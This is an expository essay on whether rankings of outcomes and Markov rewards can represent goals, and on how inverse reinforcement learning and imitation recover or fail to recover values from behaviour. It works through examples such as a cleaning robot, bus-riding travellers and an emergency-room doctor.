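A ranking of outcomes restricts behaviour only if the same outcome can turn up in more than one choice. If outcomes are complete histories that include the agent's actions, no outcome has to recur. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), showed how to construct a utility function that fits any given behaviour. It assigns 1 to every history in which the agent always does what it would actually do, and 0 to every other history. The agent's behaviour therefore guarantees the maximum utility. Grace (2021) illustrates this with a creature that just twitches on the ground.

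With this construction, we can also excuse choices that look like plain mistakes. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a penny for each swap. Starting with C, they swap it for B, then for A, and then for C again, which leaves them with the original item and three pence less. Someone who foresaw the whole sequence would avoid this, but *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes another sequence that costs even a far-sighted person a penny. The person has lost three pence for nothing if the outcomes are items and money, but if the outcomes are histories, we can say that they wanted to make this series of swaps and were willing to pay for it.

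*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* accepts that no behaviour on its own could refute expected utility theory understood this broadly. The same is true of many respectable scientific theories, which can be tested only together with other assumptions. We often have good evidence about what people believe and want. For example, players at a world chess championship want to win and know where the pieces are, so if one of them gave away a queen for no reason, we would not conclude that the player had wanted to give it away.

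Richer outcomes also don't work with von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of measuring utility. To measure the mother's utilities, we would offer her a lottery between "Abbie gets the treat as a gift" and "Ben gets the treat as a gift". But winning a treat in a lottery is not the same as getting it as a gift, so this lottery is as impossible as a six-egg omelette made with a rotten egg. Jeffrey's theory avoids the problem, because the mother can rank the proposition "Abbie or Ben gets the treat as a gift" without any lottery.

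### Broome's limit on new distinctions

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome proposed that we treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

The mother's coin passes this test. Ben has an equal claim, and he gets an equal chance if Abbie wins a toss but not if the mother simply picks her. It is reasonable to care about this difference, so we may count winning the toss and being picked as different outcomes. Tossing a copper coin and tossing a silver one must count as the same outcome unless there is some reason to care which coin it is. Shah's construction fails the test because it gives different utilities to histories that may differ only in a single twitch.

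The test requires a view about which preferences are rational, and the axioms don't supply one. If you think people can rationally prefer anything to anything, Broome's limit excludes nothing. An observer also can't apply the test from behaviour alone, because someone who goes round the circle from C back to C might have a good reason to enjoy the trip.

A case devised by the economist Maurice Allais shows how people can disagree about the result. An urn contains 80 red balls, 19 green ones and one blue one, and someone will draw a ball.

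| Option | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| B | £0 | £1,200 | £0 |
| C | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| D | £1,000 | £1,200 | £0 |

Many people prefer B to A but C to D. If only money matters, these preferences conflict with Savage's sure-thing principle, because the two pairs differ only in the payoff for drawing a red ball.

We can remove the conflict by describing the result of D when the ball is blue as "£0 after turning down a certain £1,000". Part of what makes this worse than simply getting £0 may be frustration, which anyone could reasonably want to avoid. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* removes this factor by supposing that the draw takes place after your death and that the money goes to children who know nothing about the draw. If you still prefer C to D, you must care about the risk itself. Broome's limit allows the new description only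 if it is rational to care about this, which decision theorists dispute. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin 2021) examines the same defence in Allais's case, Ellsberg's case and examples by the economist Amartya Sen.

### Choices that depend on what else is available

In one of Sen's examples, a host offers you cake, and it would be greedy to take the biggest piece but fine to take any other. From a big, a medium and a small piece, you may take the medium or the small one. If the big piece has gone, the medium one is the biggest left, and you may take only the small one. A ranking of the pieces would have to put medium and small level to fit the first choice, but small above medium to fit the second. This rule of politeness therefore violates Brown's dominance condition.

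*Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen 1997) gives two reasons why the act of choosing can matter in itself. People may care about the process, including who does the choosing, as Clara and the mother do. They may also have to choose before they have finished comparing the options, and an observer who infers a preference from such a choice will attribute to the person a preference they have not yet formed.

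We could rewrite the outcome as "you took the biggest piece on offer". Dietrich and List warn against going further and including the whole situation in the description of each option. Every option would then occur in only one situation, and a ranking could fit any set of moral rules, but only by listing what the rules permit in each case.

Their alternative keeps the options and the situations separate. A reason-based representation specifies which properties matter in each situation, and which sets of properties outweigh which others. Some properties belong to an option whatever the alternatives, such as a meal being vegetarian, while others depend on the alternatives, such as a meal having the most calories on the menu. For the cake, only the property "biggest on offer" matters, and lacking it outweighs having it. This rule gives the right answer for both choices and for any new plate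 of cakes with different sizes.

The method can represent theories that Brown's ranking could not. For example, the theory that accepts 0.8 of the best needs only the property "at least 0.8 times as good as every alternative". The method can also represent an absolute prohibition on violating rights, which permits nothing when every option violates a right. Dietrich and List call a theory consequentialist only if the properties that matter never depend on the situation, so representing these theories this way does not make them consequentialist.

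Reason-based representations also become empty if we allow properties such as "being the medium piece on this particular plate", because they could then represent any rule. Dietrich and List therefore suggest excluding such properties, which requires a judgement about what could matter morally, as Broome's limit does.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz agrees that politeness is not a property of a biscuit, and that to represent realistic preferences we need to describe the alternatives in enough detail to include it. But he thinks we can keep the ordinary expected-utility rule and put the restrictions on the utility function.

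### What rewritten values predict

The mother's case shows how such a restriction leads to predictions. From her three preferences we can infer only that the fairness of a toss is worth more than 0.5, which is half the gap between the two gifts. Suppose we learn that it is worth 2, and assume that this value is the same whichever child wins. She should then toss the coin whenever the gap between the gifts is less than 4. If Ben has missed lunch and a gift to him is now worth 14, with Abbie's still worth 9, the toss is worth (11 + 16)/2 = 13.5. This is less than 14, so we can make the testable prediction that she will give the treat straight to Ben.

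Other predictions show that the outcomes are not fully described. If every toss adds 2, a coin that favours Ben nine times in ten is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.9 and a fair coin is worth 11.5, so the mother should prefer the weighted coin. If she thinks a weighted coin is unfair, the description of the outcome has to include the odds.

Suppose the mother tosses the fair coin and Abbie wins. Giving Abbie the treat is now worth 11, but tossing again is worth 11.5, so by these numbers the mother should keep tossing until Ben wins. Someone who cares about fairness would surely stop after the first toss. We can explain this by adding that a toss is fair only if the mother respects the result. A second toss that ignores the first is then worth only 9.5, so she gives Abbie the treat.

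These corrections describe part of what the mother values, and they apply to any other parent or prize if we assume fairness works the same way there. We can't use Shah's construction to predict whether she will toss again, because we would have to know what she will do before deciding which histories get a utility of 1.

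## Rankings of policies that no reward function can produce

We can fit any behaviour by assigning values to complete histories, but only if we already know the behaviour. Reinforcement learning usually uses a much simpler Markov reward, which is given at each step and depends only on the agent's current situation, or state, its action and perhaps the next state. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward.

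Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examine this hypothesis with a thought experiment. Alice knows how she would like a learning agent, Bob, to behave in a particular environment, but she can influence him only by choosing the rewards. Bob will maximise his expected return from a fixed starting state. Alice therefore has to convert a preference over policies into a preference over single steps. Her wish can take three forms:

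- a set of acceptable policies, each of which must have a higher value than every other policy (in a stricter version, the acceptable policies must also be equally good);
- an order on policies, which their values must match;
- an order on trajectories of a fixed length, which their returns must match.

Alice may leave some policies or trajectories unranked. By ranking trajectories, she can express preferences about how Bob reaches a goal as well as whether he reaches it.

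### One job on each shift

The simplest wish that Alice can't express with a reward function needs only two states and two actions. Suppose a cleaning robot alternates between a morning shift and an evening shift, and can sweep or mop on each. Its owner wants it to sweep on one shift and mop on the other, but doesn't mind which comes first. Let the rewards be *a* for sweeping and *b* for mopping in the morning, and *c* for sweeping and *d* for mopping in the evening.

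| Morning | Evening | Acceptable? | Reward per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| sweep | mop | yes | *a* + *d* |
| mop | sweep | yes | *b* + *c* |
| sweep | sweep | no | *a* + *c* |
| mop | mop | no | *b* + *d* |

The rewards of the two acceptable policies add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the rewards of the two unacceptable ones. Suppose both acceptable policies are optimal and each earn 10 a day. The unacceptable policies must then earn 20 between them, and since neither can earn more than 10, both are optimal too.

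No reward function can satisfy the less strict version of the wish either, because if each acceptable policy earned more than each unacceptable one, the two sums couldn't be equal. Discounting doesn't change this, because it shrinks both evening rewards by the same factor.

A Markov reward can't express the owner's wish because the reward for mopping in the evening can't depend on what the robot did in the morning. We can restate the wish as an order on the four policies or on the four possible trajectories of one day, so the same example rules out a general method for the other two kinds of wish. Abel and colleagues conclude that for each kind, there is an environment and a wish that no Markov reward can express in it.

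The researchers generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward function. This was more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

### Remembering the direction

As another example, suppose a robot on a grid may start on any square and should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state is just the robot's position, there are four acceptable policies: always up, always down, always left and always right. A reward function that makes all four optimal must make every direction optimal on every square. But any policy that takes an optimal action in every state is optimal, so zigzagging across the grid would be optimal too.

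In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) give a version in which the robot should circle an obstacle, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Any reward that makes both directions optimal also makes it optimal to step back and forth between two squares forever.

We can solve both problems by including the robot's last action in the state. The robot on the open grid then earns 1 for its first move and for every move that repeats the previous direction, and 0 for any other move, so it earns more by going straight than by turning. Similarly, we can split the cleaning robot's evening state into "evening after sweeping" and "evening after mopping", and reward the robot for doing the job it didn't do last.

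This is a modest version of the enlarged outcomes that moral philosophers use to represent duties, because the state includes only the one fact that matters instead of the whole history. The open grid needs at most five times as many states, since the last move was either in one of four directions or there was no last move. Remembering every move would require far more states, because a robot with four possible moves can make about 1.1 trillion different sequences of twenty moves.

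Researchers have recently looked for ways to reduce how much history an agent needs. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms under which an agent can evaluate plans one period at a time even though its preferences depend on the entire past. One axiom requires the agent's current preferences to agree with those it will have after seeing the next state. The resulting formula is the starting point for replacing the full history with a smaller state.

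### Finding a reward where one exists

Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that find a suitable reward or establish that there is none. For each policy, the algorithms first calculate how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps if there is discounting. The policy's value is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. Each of Alice's requirements is therefore a linear equation or inequality in the unknown rewards, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can solve them together.

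For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm only needs to compare these policies with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Any policy can be turned into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its value. If we start from an unacceptable policy and the optimal policy is acceptable, the last unacceptable policy before the sequence first reaches an acceptable one is a neighbour. The starting policy is therefore no better than that neighbour, which the algorithm has already made worse than every acceptable policy.

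In the strict version, the program requires the acceptable policies to have equal value and maximizes the margin ε by which they all beat their neighbours. For the cleaning robot, "sweep, then mop" must beat "sweep twice", so *d* − *c* is at least ε. It must also beat "mop twice", so *a* − *b* is at least ε. Adding these inequalities shows that "sweep, then mop" beats "mop, then sweep" by at least 2ε. But these are the two acceptable policies, which must have equal value, so ε can't be positive and no suitable reward function exists.

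The algorithm's running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem, but that size includes the number of policies on Alice's list. A grid of 25 squares with four moves has more than a quadrillion deterministic policies, so ranking them all is impractical. The algorithm also works only if rewards can be any numbers. If they can only be 0 or 1, finding a reward function that matches an order on policies is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case.

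Alice also has to know the environment. A suitable reward may exist in each of two environments without any single reward working in both.

One experiment used a small grid with a goal and a fire, in which the robot slipped sideways 35 per cent of the time. The acceptable policies were very cautious. On squares next to the fire, the robot relied on slipping to make progress rather than risk a move that might end in the fire. With the reward the algorithm produced, a standard learning method quickly found one of these policies. The usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour.

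### When preferences over histories produce a reward

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) starts with preferences over outcomes instead of policies. The outcomes are histories, finite sequences of observations and actions, and the agent or its designer ranks lotteries over them. One policy is at least as good as another if, beyond some length, the histories it produces are always at least as good. A Markov reward with suitable discounting can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. The first four, from von Neumann and Morgenstern, are completeness, transitivity, continuity (which rules out infinitely good or bad outcomes) and independence (which keeps the order of two lotteries the same when we mix a third into both). The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, requires that adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies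 the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ between 0 and 1. This factor can depend on the step but is the same for every pair of histories.

The first four axioms give a utility *u* for every history, so we can define the reward for a step as the increase in utility from adding that step to the history. This reward could depend on everything that happened before the step. The fifth axiom removes that dependence.

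Suppose the step *t* is a ten-minute wait, and it can come before either dinner or a phone call. If γ is 0.5, dinner after the wait is better than the call after the wait by half as much as dinner now is better than the call now. "Half as much" has a meaning in terms of preferences alone, because we can test it with lotteries. For any histories *A* and *B*, these lotteries must be equally good:

- "*t*, then *A*" with probability 1/(1 + γ), and *B* with probability γ/(1 + γ)
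- "*t*, then *B*" with probability 1/(1 + γ), and *A* with probability γ/(1 + γ)

Taking expected utilities and multiplying by 1 + γ gives

*u*(*t*, then *A*) + γ*u*(*B*) = *u*(*t*, then *B*) + γ*u*(*A*)

Now let *B* be the empty history, in which nothing happens, and give it a utility of 0. The equation becomes

*u*(*t*, then *A*) = *u*(*t*) + γ*u*(*A*)

The reward for a step is therefore the utility of that step on its own. Applying the equation repeatedly splits any history into a discounted sum of these rewards. The rewards are unique except for their unit, but determining them requires preferences over many histories and lotteries that the agent may never be able to choose.

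The fifth axiom prohibits a shared first step from reversing the ranking of what follows, much as Savage's P2 prohibits outcomes that two acts share from affecting the preference between them. The owner of the cleaning robot violates this axiom by preferring mopping in the evening after a morning of sweeping, but sweeping in the evening after a morning of mopping. Multiplying the strength of a preference by a nonnegative factor never reverses it, so no utilities for the two evenings can produce both preferences.

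Aversion to risk can cause the same problem. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses to receive 0 or 1. It evaluates policies by their average total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Choosing the opposite of what it received always gives a total of 1, so the variance is 0 and the score is 1. The agent therefore has to remember the first reward, and Bowling and colleagues point out that adding that reward to the state solves the problem.

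Other goals violate independence. Suppose a courier wants to deliver as many parcels as possible while using at most 10 litres of fuel on average.

| Plan | Fuel (litres) | Parcels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 |
| B | 12 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 3 |
| A or C, by coin toss | 8 | 4 |
| B or C, by coin toss | 9 | 5.5 |

The courier prefers A to B because B exceeds the fuel limit. But when each is mixed with C in the same proportion, both mixtures are within the limit, and the courier prefers the one with B because it delivers more parcels. No reward function, even one that depends on the full history, can represent this ranking of lotteries, because mixing in this way never reverses a preference under expected utility.

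### States the agent never reaches

Abel and colleagues give another kind of counterexample, in which Alice accepts only one of two policies that differ solely in a state Bob never reaches. Both policies produce the same behaviour, so every reward gives them the same value. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal should concern what happens, and that Alice has no reason to prefer one policy if both lead to the same histories. They also worry that if a goal just describes the desired policy, an agent needs only enough intelligence to follow instructions.

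Alice might care what Bob would do in an emergency even if none occurs. This is reasonable if she isn't certain that none will occur. But then an emergency has some chance of occurring, so the two policies can lead to different histories, and a reward can distinguish them. A reward can fail to capture her preference only if she still has it when an emergency is impossible.

This reply works for the grid example if the robot always starts on the same square. The four straight paths then share only that square, so we can reward each step that moves directly away from it and give nothing for any other step. A robot that reaches the edge also earns the reward each time it pushes against the wall. These rewards single out the four paths but are no useful guide to what the robot should do on squares it never visits. The reply fails for the circuits round the obstacle, because both circuits cross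 the same squares in opposite directions. It also fails for the cleaning robot, which works both shifts whatever it does.

### Optimal policies without a reward

A preference that no reward function can express may still have an optimal policy. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, define a Direct Preference Process, which has observations and actions but replaces rewards with a ranking of lotteries over trajectories of a fixed, finite length. A policy is optimal if no other policy does better after any history that could occur.

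They prove that such a policy exists if the ranking is complete, transitive and consistent. Consistency is weaker than independence. It requires that if *B* is at least as good as *A*, *B* remains at least as good when the same lottery is mixed into both, but it allows the mixing to turn a strict preference into a tie.

We construct the policy by choosing the best final action after each possible history, then the best second-to-last action given those choices, and so on back to the start. Consistency ensures that improving what the agent does after one observation never makes the whole plan worse.

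Clara has preferences of this kind if she gives absolute priority to avoiding any risk of breaking her own promises. These preferences violate continuity, so no reward function represents them, even one that depends on the entire history. Clara can still find a best plan by working backwards. We could then define a reward function that rewards her for following that plan, but we would have to find the plan first, and the function might not rank her other plans correctly.

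Without consistency there may be no optimal policy. In a simplified version of an example by Colaço Carr and colleagues, an agent sees a coin land and then decides whether to ring a bell. It wants to ring as rarely as possible unless the coin is certain to be heads, when it prefers to ring. Before the toss, the best plan is never to ring, but after the coin lands heads, ringing is better. No policy is best at both times, even though the agent's ranking is complete and transitive.

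### Rewards with more than one component

We can also keep rewards but let each one consist of several numbers. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives each component a minimum total and accepts any policy that meets all the minimums. For the cleaning robot, let mopping earn 1 on the first component and −1 on the second, while sweeping earns 0 on both. With a discount factor of 0.9 per shift, the totals are:

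| Policy | First total | Second total |
|---|---|---|
| sweep twice | 0 | 0 |
| sweep, then mop | 4.7 | −4.7 |
| mop, then sweep | 5.3 | −5.3 |
| mop twice | 10 | −10 |

If the minimums are 2 and −8, only the two acceptable policies pass. Miura proves that some reward of this kind can separate any acceptable deterministic policies from any unacceptable ones, unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy take the same actions in the same states equally often. The reward never needs more components than there are unacceptable policies.

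The restriction to deterministic policies matters because a robot that tosses a coin on every shift to decide whether to mop has totals of 5 and −5, so it passes, even though it does the same job twice on half of all days. If the state includes the morning's job, the owner can avoid this by rewarding the right combination directly.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) represents strict priorities like Clara's with rewards that have several components. It builds on a 1954 result by Melvin Hausner, who showed that we can still calculate expected utilities without assuming continuity, but each may be a list of numbers. To compare two lists, we look at the first number and use later ones only to break ties. If the agent considers any chance of a disaster worse than any safe outcome, two numbers are enough. The first depends only on the probability of disaster,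 and the second ranks plans that are equally safe.

Suppose the traveller can walk home by road in forty minutes, or save ten minutes by crossing a railway line, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being hit by a train. A traveller who puts safety strictly first will take the road. A single reward function produces the same choice if the penalty for an accident is greater than the penalty for a million extra minutes of walking. If another crossing also saves ten minutes but the risk is 1 in 10 million, the penalty has to exceed that for 100 million minutes. A large enough penalty can be chosen for any known set of routes, but whatever finite penalty is chosen, it will be too small for a possible route with a low enough risk.

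With suitable discounting, there is always a policy for these ordered rewards, as for ordinary ones, that is best from every starting state, depends only on the current state and never randomises. Under a limit on an average total, like the courier's fuel limit, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that priorities that allow no trade-off may be uncommon in practice.

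*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) lists ways of specifying goals that can express more than a Markov reward, including logical formulas about the order of events and programs that compute rewards. It also cites 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues on goals such as keeping a running total within a given range, which an agent can pursue if its state includes the total so far. Markov rewards remain attractive because an agent can calculate a state's value from the next reward and the next state's value, without considering how it reached the current state.

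## Inferring what someone values from what they choose

Even if a Markov reward explains someone's behaviour, we may not be able to tell which one. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of finding a reward function that makes a given policy optimal, given a description of the environment. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the set of all reward functions that fit a given policy.

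The rewards that fit a person's policy always include one that gives 0 at every step. This reward is useless because every policy then has a return of 0, so whatever the person does is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that Ng and Russell therefore looked for a reward that fits the policy and also has other desirable properties. In particular, they preferred rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This rules out the zero reward, but the person's real reward may not be the one with the widest margin.

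### Two travellers who take the same bus

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a large family of changes to the reward that never affect which policies are optimal. We give each state a number, called its potential, and add the next state's potential minus the current state's to the reward for each step. (Any discount factor multiplies the next state's potential.) Over a trajectory, all the potentials cancel except those of the first and last states. If every trajectory starts at the office and ends at home, every return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

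Nora and Omar travel home from the office and can go through the bus stop if they like. Each wait at the stop gets them home with probability 0.5. Nora loses one point for every ten minutes, like the traveller in the earlier example. We get Omar's rewards from Nora's by assigning a potential of 4 to the stop and 0 to the office and home.

| Step | Nora's reward | Omar's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk home from the office | −4 | −4 |
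| Go to the stop | −1 | 3 |
| Wait at the stop | −1 | −3 on average |
| Walk home from the stop | −4 | −8 |

Omar enjoys the walk to the stop but hates waiting there. The walk is worth −1 to Nora and 3 to Omar, and the value of being at the stop is −2 for Nora and −6 for Omar. At the office, going to the stop is therefore worth −1 − 2 = −3 to Nora and 3 − 6 = −3 to Omar. Walking home is worth −4 to both, so they both take the bus.

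Now suppose the service gets worse, and each wait gets them home with probability 0.4. They then wait 2.5 times on average. Going to the stop is now worth −1 − 2.5 = −3.5 to Nora, who still takes the bus. If Omar loses 3 points for every wait, going to the stop is worth 3 − 7.5 = −4.5 to him, so he walks.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which holds whatever the odds of the bus, because the theorem concerns rewards that depend on where each step leads. With the stop's potential at 4, Omar loses 5 points on a wait if the bus takes him home and 1 point if it doesn't come. His average loss per wait is 3 at the old odds and 2.6 at the new ones, so going to the stop is now worth 3 − 2.6 × 2.5 = −3.5, the same as for Nora. His behaviour at the old odds doesn't show whether he loses 3 points on every wait or 5 on some and 1 on others.

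### Noisy choices and a second environment

As with the Bradley–Terry judge, mistakes can reveal more than perfect choices. Suppose Nora picks each action with a probability that is a logistic function of its advantage over the alternative. She then goes to the stop 73 per cent of the time and, once there, waits 88 per cent of the time. An observer who knows how noisy she is can rule out the zero reward, which would make both figures 50 per cent, and a reward twice as large, which would raise them to 88 and 98 per cent. But Omar chooses with the same frequencies as Nora, because the gaps between his options equal hers.

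Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a general version of this for agents whose choices have a known amount of randomness. For any values we assign to the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed choices. With *n* states and *k* actions in each, there are *nk* rewards to find. The choice frequencies in each state must sum to 1, so they supply only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers in total, which leaves one unknown for every state.

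Observing choices in a second environment can reveal the missing numbers. After the bus service gets worse, Nora goes to the stop 62 per cent of the time, while Omar, if he loses 3 points on every wait, goes 38 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that observing choices made under the same reward but with two different sets of transition probabilities, or two discount factors, determines the reward up to an added constant, if the two environments differ in the right ways. But no change to the bus service would reveal whether Nora gained 10 points for being at the office, whichever way she left it, because all her journeys start there.

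### Which data leave which ambiguity

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what each kind of data leaves undetermined about a reward function, even when the data is unlimited.

| Data from one environment | Changes to the reward that the data can't detect |
|---|---|
| Q-values | shifting reward between the possible results of an action, if the average stays the same |
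| Choices with known noise | the same shifts, and potential-based changes |
| All the optimal actions in every state | any change that keeps exactly the same actions optimal |
| Preferences over lotteries between whole trajectories | changes of scale, changes to steps the agent can't reach, and potential-based changes that give every starting state the same potential |
| Comparisons of segments with known noise | changes to impossible steps |

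Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what we want the reward for. If we want an optimal policy for the same environment, nearly all the data that Skalse and colleagues consider are good enough, because all the rewards that fit the data have the same optimal policies. The main exception is noiseless comparisons between trajectories. These give only the order of the trajectories, and in an environment with chance events we need cardinal information, as we did for the umbrella. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presented an algorithm that relies on a similar fact. With it, a learner can do almost as well as an expert, by the expert's own standards, without finding the expert's reward.

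Ambiguity about the reward matters much more in a new environment. We could also explain Omar's old choices by supposing that he gains 94 points when the bus comes and loses 100 when it doesn't, since this averages −3 at even odds. At the new odds it averages −22.4. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on the next state, then for any action whose results have new probabilities, and any average we choose, some reward fits the old data and gives the action that average. This holds even if the observer knows all the Q-values. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a related result for using the reward with a different discount factor.

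### Separating values from mistakes

The methods so far assume that the person plans perfectly or makes random errors of a known size. But people also make systematic errors, such as forgetting things or looking only a few steps ahead. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function together with a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. Any reward function then fits any policy, because the planner might produce that policy whatever the reward is. Observing the person in more environments may not help, since their planning might go wrong in each.

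A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They find three absurd explanations that are almost as simple as any explanation could be:

- the person wants nothing and follows the policy anyway;
- the person wants only to do whatever the policy prescribes at each moment, and does it;
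- the person wants only to avoid doing what the policy prescribes, and always picks the action they like least.

Each of these programs needs only the policy and a few extra instructions. Any other explanation must also generate the policy, so it can't be much shorter.

They also show that we can reverse both the reward and the planner with almost no added complexity. Perhaps Nora wants to get home quickly and plans well, or perhaps she wants the journey to last as long as possible and always chooses the worst way to achieve that. The two programs differ by a pair of minus signs, but anyone trying to help Nora would do opposite things depending on which they believed.

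Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. They point out that a full account of human biases would need a lot of detail, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and centuries of work have not produced a simple method for separating values from mistakes.

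These arguments don't establish the conjecture. If the behaviour really does come from someone pursuing goals imperfectly, the sensible explanation could be very complicated and still be the shortest program that generates the behaviour. The same reasoning would also seem to apply to physics. We could describe the history of the universe as a bare list of events without laws, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

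This reply works better against the absurd explanations than against the reversed one. The shortest program might leave out the unnecessary minus signs, but such a small difference in length can depend on the programming language, so it would be unwise to use it to judge what Nora wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions about what people are likely to value and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that people must already share some of them, because we often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Like Broome's limit on how finely we may describe outcomes, these assumptions can't come from observing behaviour alone.

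### Why difficult decisions reveal more

With suitable assumptions about how people decide, we can sometimes measure their values quite precisely. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider a doctor in an emergency room who must decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. After seeing a patient's records and test results, the doctor puts the chance of a heart attack at *q*. Treating someone who doesn't need it has a cost of *c*, and failing to treat someone who does has a cost of 1 − *c*. The expected costs are:

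- treating: (1 − *q*)*c*
- not treating: *q*(1 − *c*)

Treating is at least as good as not treating when *q* ≥ *c*. A doctor who treats patients with a 22 per cent chance of a heart attack, but not those with an 18 per cent chance, must have a *c* between 0.18 and 0.22. This doctor considers a missed heart attack about four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

We can't learn *c* from how a doctor treats patients whose condition is obvious. Every doctor treats someone who is certainly having a heart attack and sends home someone who certainly isn't, whatever relative weight they give the two mistakes. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if every case is this clear, we can't infer *c* from any number of decisions. The informative decisions are those about patients close to the doctor's threshold, because doctors with slightly different values would decide differently.

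To estimate *c* to within ε, we need to see at least one patient just below the threshold and one just above it. Let *p*꜀ be the density of patients near the threshold, so that the chance that a patient falls within ε of it on a given side is at least *p*꜀ε. The chance of seeing nobody on that side in *m* decisions is then at most e^(−*mp*꜀ε). There are two sides, so the estimate is accurate with probability at least 1 − δ if

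*m* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (*p*꜀ε)

If patients' chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the density is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find *c* to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If only a tenth as many patients are near the threshold, we need 738 decisions. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can reduce these numbers by more than a constant factor.

The doctor need not be perfectly rational. Suppose the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but makes the best possible use of them. An observer who knows this can calculate the chance of a heart attack from those two measurements and apply the same formula. If the observer doesn't know which information the doctor ignores, they may still be able to find *c*, but the number of decisions required for Laidlaw and Russell's guarantee can grow with the square of the desired precision. If the observer assumes only that the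 doctor's decisions are nearly optimal, even unlimited data may leave *c* uncertain.

The method assumes that the observer and the doctor agree about the probabilities. If the doctor thinks every patient's chance is twice what it really is, an observer who sees a threshold of 0.2 will infer that the doctor's *c* is 0.2, when it is actually 0.4. As with Mr Smith's bets on his wife's survival, the choices alone don't separate beliefs from values.

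### Copying the actions instead

If we only want to reproduce what someone does, we could copy their actions without inferring their values. Researchers call this behaviour cloning. They use a record of what an expert did in each state to train a model to predict the expert's action.

Mistakes can accumulate when a learner imitates an expert. A small error may take the learner to a state the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow and is likely to make a larger error. Suppose a learner has a 0.1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step, and that one mistake ruins that step and all later ones. In a task of 100 steps, the expected number of ruined steps is at most 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1), or about 5. In a task of 200 steps it is at most about 20, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the limit.

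When the list of possible actions is finite, as in chess, an imitator's errors grow at most polynomially with the length of the task. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, trace this limit to Ross and Bagnell (2010). Foster and colleagues (2024) show that a suitable training method can sometimes remove the dependence on length.

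Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the problem is worse for robots, because their movements can vary continuously. A robot's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the expert's behaviour is smooth and predictable and the physical system naturally settles down after a disturbance. If an error doubled at every step, a deviation of one millimetre would grow to more than a kilometre after twenty steps.

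The proof uses two possible physical systems, each with its own expert. The learner can't tell from its data which system it is in. Both systems are stable if the learner does nothing, but then it isn't copying the expert. If it copies the expert's corrections closely, it makes one of the two systems unstable. Inferring a reward from the same data doesn't avoid the problem unless the learner can also find out how the system works, for instance by practising in it.

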